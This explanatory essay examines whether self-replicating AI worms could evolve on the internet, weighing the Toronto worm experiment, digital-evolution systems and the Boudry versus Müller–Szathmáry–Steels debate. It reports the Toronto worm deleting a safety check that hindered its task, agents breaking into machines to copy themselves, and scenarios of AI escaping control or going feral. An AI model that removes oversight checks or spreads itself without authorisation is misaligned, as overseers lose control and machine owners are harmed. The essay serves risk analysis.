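Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce. The internet usually meets this condition, because a worm needs a way into a machine that belongs to somebody else. The Toronto team's AI worm produced a working copy in only a third of its attempts, even though every machine on its network was vulnerable and undefended. But reproduction is easier where owners haven't installed fixes for known flaws. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, using a flaw for which a fix had been available for months. On unpatched machines, a program with one old method can keep reproducing, and a new method would gain it little.

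New individuals must also create new ways of meeting that requirement. The internet keeps gaining places for replicators to live, such as new devices, software and package registries, but people build nearly all of them. The Shai-Hulud worm, for example, spread through npm, which programmers had created for their own purposes. Replicators occasionally create new places to live for one another, as when the Pinfi virus travelled inside worms. This happened constantly in Tierra because the programs filled the memory and kept running into each other. On the internet, self-replicators are a tiny fraction of the software on most machines, and they rarely come into contact.

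When a worm spreads widely, defenders respond with new scanner patterns and security updates, which change the conditions that later replicators face. In Avida, host programs evolved to perform harder functions under a similar kind of pressure from parasites. However, a security update mostly closes off an opportunity without creating another, so the internet seems to only partly meet the condition that replicators create new opportunities for later ones.

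Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. AI agents such as the Toronto worm, which chose its own targets and methods, meet this condition much better than older malware. But every copy of the worm used the same model, so no copy had better judgement to pass on than any other.

Finally, the way the system represents individuals should not cap their complexity. Ordinary computers largely meet this requirement. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* estimates that the number of different programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or run forever without doing anything. In practice, larger programs also take longer to send and fit on fewer machines.

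A language model that never changes may also limit which capabilities the code using it can evolve. Hughes and colleagues infer from Soros and Stanley's conditions that a system can't become open-ended by learning from a fixed body of data. The Toronto worm partly avoided this limit by looking up security information published after its model was trained, but people had written that information.

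Turney would require more than these four conditions. He adds fission, fusion and cooperation to variation, heredity and selection, and finds that together these can account for the major transitions in the history of life and culture. Malware programs have merged a few times, but there is no known lineage in which the merged programs merged again.

The internet's biggest shortcoming as a place for code to evolve is that copies made on ordinary computers hardly ever differ and pass on their differences, which all of these conditions assume they do.

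### Population, computing power and defenders

Large populations help evolution because they produce more variants. A comment on Boudry's blog describes viruses and worms as a decades-long natural experiment with billions of machines to attack. Avida's populations, by contrast, contained only 3,600 programs.

But evolution depends on the number of variants, and copying errors on the internet produce few. Suppose a 1 MB worm makes 500,000 copies in an outbreak. At the illustrative error rate of one altered copy in 125 million, there is about a 1 in 250 chance that the outbreak contains even one mutant. By comparison, the Avida populations that researchers rewarded for nine functions produced an average of 12.2 million distinct programs each.

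A replicator that carried its own language model would make more copying errors because it would be much larger. If the model took up 50 gigabytes and nothing corrected the errors, about one copy in 2,500 would contain one. Most of these errors would change just one of the model's billions of numbers and would probably have no noticeable effect.

Such a replicator could also run on far fewer machines than an ordinary worm. The Toronto team used two classes of GPU that have shipped in the millions over the past four years, mainly to cloud providers, research clusters and company networks. The team's design partly overcomes this limit by letting copies on weaker machines send their questions to a GPU elsewhere. Scarcity would make the replicators compete, which is necessary for selection, but it would also limit their population. People who pay for expensive GPUs also have good reason to notice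 unauthorized use.

Defenders could hinder or encourage the evolution of new capabilities. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics and pests to pesticides.

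The argument is sound for a population that varies. Antibiotics lead to resistance because a large population of bacteria usually contains a few resistant cells, or soon produces some. A population of identical worms neither contains nor produces such variants. If a security update fixes the only weakness the worms can exploit, it blocks every copy, and a programmer has to write the next version.

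AI agents fall somewhere in between. Some copies might get past a defence that stopped the rest, but this could be luck, as with the Toronto worm's repeated attempts. Their offspring would be no better at evading that defence unless they inherited something useful from the experience.

### How quickly the generations pass

In 2008 Iliopoulos and colleagues expected malware to match the 31,500 generations of the citrate-eating *E. coli* within weeks. But the Toronto worm averaged only 5.1 generations in seven days, or one every 33 hours. At that rate, 31,500 generations would take about 118 years.

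This is only a rough guide, and it could be wrong in either direction. The network had 33 machines, and the spread slowed as the easily infected ones ran out, so a larger network might have allowed longer chains of copies. But the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs, and they acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if an attacker had started with a single suitable machine. Nobody was trying to remove the worm, either.

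Simple worms copy themselves far faster, so the 2008 estimate is plausible for them, but fast copying achieves little without variation. If one copy in 125 million is altered, a line of descent 31,500 generations long would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing even one copying error, whereas the bacteria had been mutating throughout.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a much faster hypothetical process, in which AI systems copy and edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 edits an hour, they would reach 31,500 edits in about 32 hours. But a worm must also find and enter another machine in each generation, which made up most of the Toronto worm's activity.

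Selection also takes time. Suppose one copy in a million has a heritable advantage and leaves 10% more offspring than the others. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 145 generations (log 10^6 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 145), or 200 days at the Toronto worm's pace. A variant that left twice as many offspring as the others would need 20 generations, or about four weeks.

The strongest objection to the 118-year figure is that changes made by a language model may require far fewer generations than random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. In Darwinian evolution, individuals can't alter the behaviour they inherit. In Lamarckian evolution, offspring also inherit what their parents learned. In agent-directed evolution, the agents steer the changes themselves. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution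 adapts fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian.

That ranking comes from a theorem about a model, and it depends on how well the agents learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents improved greatly in 80 rounds, provides some experimental support. Eighty generations at the Toronto worm's pace would take less than four months. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers supplied the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and a worm on the internet would have neither.

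One strain of bacteria took 31,500 generations to gain one ability, and generation counts from biology are not enough to determine how long software would take. It would be more useful to know how many heritable improvements an AI replicator makes per generation, but nobody has measured that on a network.

### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with AI systems that companies and governments build and sell, rather than with worms. He begins by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many agents, and they will differ because users want them for different purposes. New agents will resemble earlier ones. Some kinds will spread more than others, for example because they are more useful or only appear to be.

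The argument also depends on two other premises. One is that competition will weaken human control until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development. The other is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, which here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, intentionally or not. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

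Hendrycks argues that heredity doesn't require reproduction and can come from developers imitating an earlier system or reusing its training data. One of the paper's examples is web browsers, which gained tabs and pop-up blockers. Rivals copied the popular features, and Internet Explorer died out. This is evolution in a broad sense, but it is author revision because programmers wrote all those features. Even if Hendrycks is right about the AI industry, a self-replicator wouldn't necessarily gain new abilities without anyone revising it.

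In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian depending on several features, including how accurately things copy themselves and how smoothly small changes lead to improvements. They class most computer viruses as a marginal case because the viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation. They also point out that Hendrycks doesn't say whether mutations in AI would come from copying errors or from designers.

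Boudry and Friederich think it matters most whether selection is blind. They compare AI development to the breeding of farm animals, in which people choose traits such as docility. They argue that competition between breeders or companies needn't change that. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well.

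They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing for many generations without human supervision. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the AI industry already resembles that case, and much less about what would happen if replicators began to evolve on an open network.

### The warnings about evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think current research is heading towards ecosystem scenarios, but they don't claim that AI has reached them. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, includes self-deploying agents and AI-written code among the signs of this trend.

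They doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for their coats, traits that didn't affect whether people could control the animals. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help a system deceive people or escape. Intelligence isn't strictly necessary for manipulation, though, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a mind.

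Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. (A version of the essay appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.) The comparison with AI agents isn't very good, since a chess program can only choose chess moves. The Toronto worm deleted a safety check because the check interfered with an assigned task, which suggests that an agent can remove a control without having evolved any desire to escape.

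Boudry's stronger point is that people can domesticate something without a central authority, as medieval farmers did with their crops. Boudry is responding to Müller and colleagues, who argue that no central authority controls a model's evolution when anyone can copy and modify it. Thousands of people with different aims can spread a model widely, and some may want it for crime, but they are still choosing what to keep. Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding and Tierra as an ecosystem on the same basis of who does the selecting.

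In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited two experiments as evidence that the threat is close. In the Fudan University experiment, AI systems copied themselves, and in Palisade's, agents broke into other machines to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues accept that neither result came from evolution but say that such abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. That is fair, because evolution can't begin without replication. But the copied models were identical to the originals, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether copies would vary in a useful way.

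The two sides also disagree about the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and colleagues had used to suggest that a global disaster might be near. Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had long been evolving in wild animals, whereas people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but said their point was about prevention, because scientists already knew the routes by which such viruses reach people, and governments could have restricted those routes.

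Boudry expects AI systems to go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them, and thinks they would be hard to eradicate. But he predicts an arms race rather than a catastrophe, since decades of conflict over malware have never produced one. That record is limited evidence, because programmers supplied nearly all the new functions in that conflict. We don't know how defenders would do against replicators that improved by themselves.

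Neither side gives a date or a probability in this exchange. Steels told the HUN-REN Centre that AI development would "eventually, and probably soon" make use of evolution's power, while the July reply says that predictions about timing deserve only limited confidence. Müller and colleagues argue for regulation as a precaution, saying that governments should act before there is scientific certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. This may be a good reason to restrict self-replicating AI, but it isn't evidence that such AI would evolve.

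The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form complex cells. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls the idea speculative. The idea doesn't depend on anything escaping onto a network.

### Copies that resist change

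One reply to these warnings is that a capable replicator would stay the same. The worms that nobody revised did stay much the same, and selection favoured exact copying in some of Hintze's experiments.

A worm that copies itself exactly depends on weaknesses that owners are gradually fixing, but it could copy itself with only some changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI systems that design their successors and shows that their average fitness can fall indefinitely. In the simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor, so there are no competing variants for selection to act on, and the successors may keep getting worse.

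If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies, fitness instead approaches the highest value that the programs can reach. Exact copies preserve a good design while inexact copies introduce changes. People control reproduction in this model, so it doesn't describe an open network, but it shows that accurate copying can help a population evolve as long as some copies differ.

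Another version of the reply is that an agent with a goal has a reason to make sure its copies share it, because a copy with other goals might work against it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) cites 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that build successors with the same goals, and on why an agent may struggle to prove that an equally capable successor is trustworthy.

Even agents that guarded their goals perfectly might gain new capabilities, because an agent can keep its goal and still rewrite its tools to pursue it better. Boudry and Friederich expect something like this from very advanced AI. They think it would design its own improvements instead of undergoing blind selection, so they expect natural selection to matter less. But software that deliberately improved itself and passed the improvements on would still be gaining capabilities without human direction, even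 if the process looked more like engineering than evolution.

### What safety tests look for

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the paper on the Fudan experiment, states that threat models for AI agents commonly include self-replication as a core capability. It describes self-replication as a "red line" that AI systems have already crossed. A test of self-replication measures whether a model can make a working copy of itself, but not whether the copy differs from the original or whether a difference would last.

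Other assessments deal with separate dangers. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines the risk of rogue AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An agent could be a serious problem inside one of these companies without ever copying itself.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems directly for evolution. Assessors would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its instances keep and pass on things such as memories, tools or code, whether anything makes those things vary, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system can act on the outside world.

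The Toronto worm would meet several of these criteria, but it lacked a regular source of lasting differences between copies that affected how well they spread. Rana and Singh want developers to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Those records would make such differences much easier to notice in systems a company runs, but nobody would be keeping records for a replicator loose on the internet.
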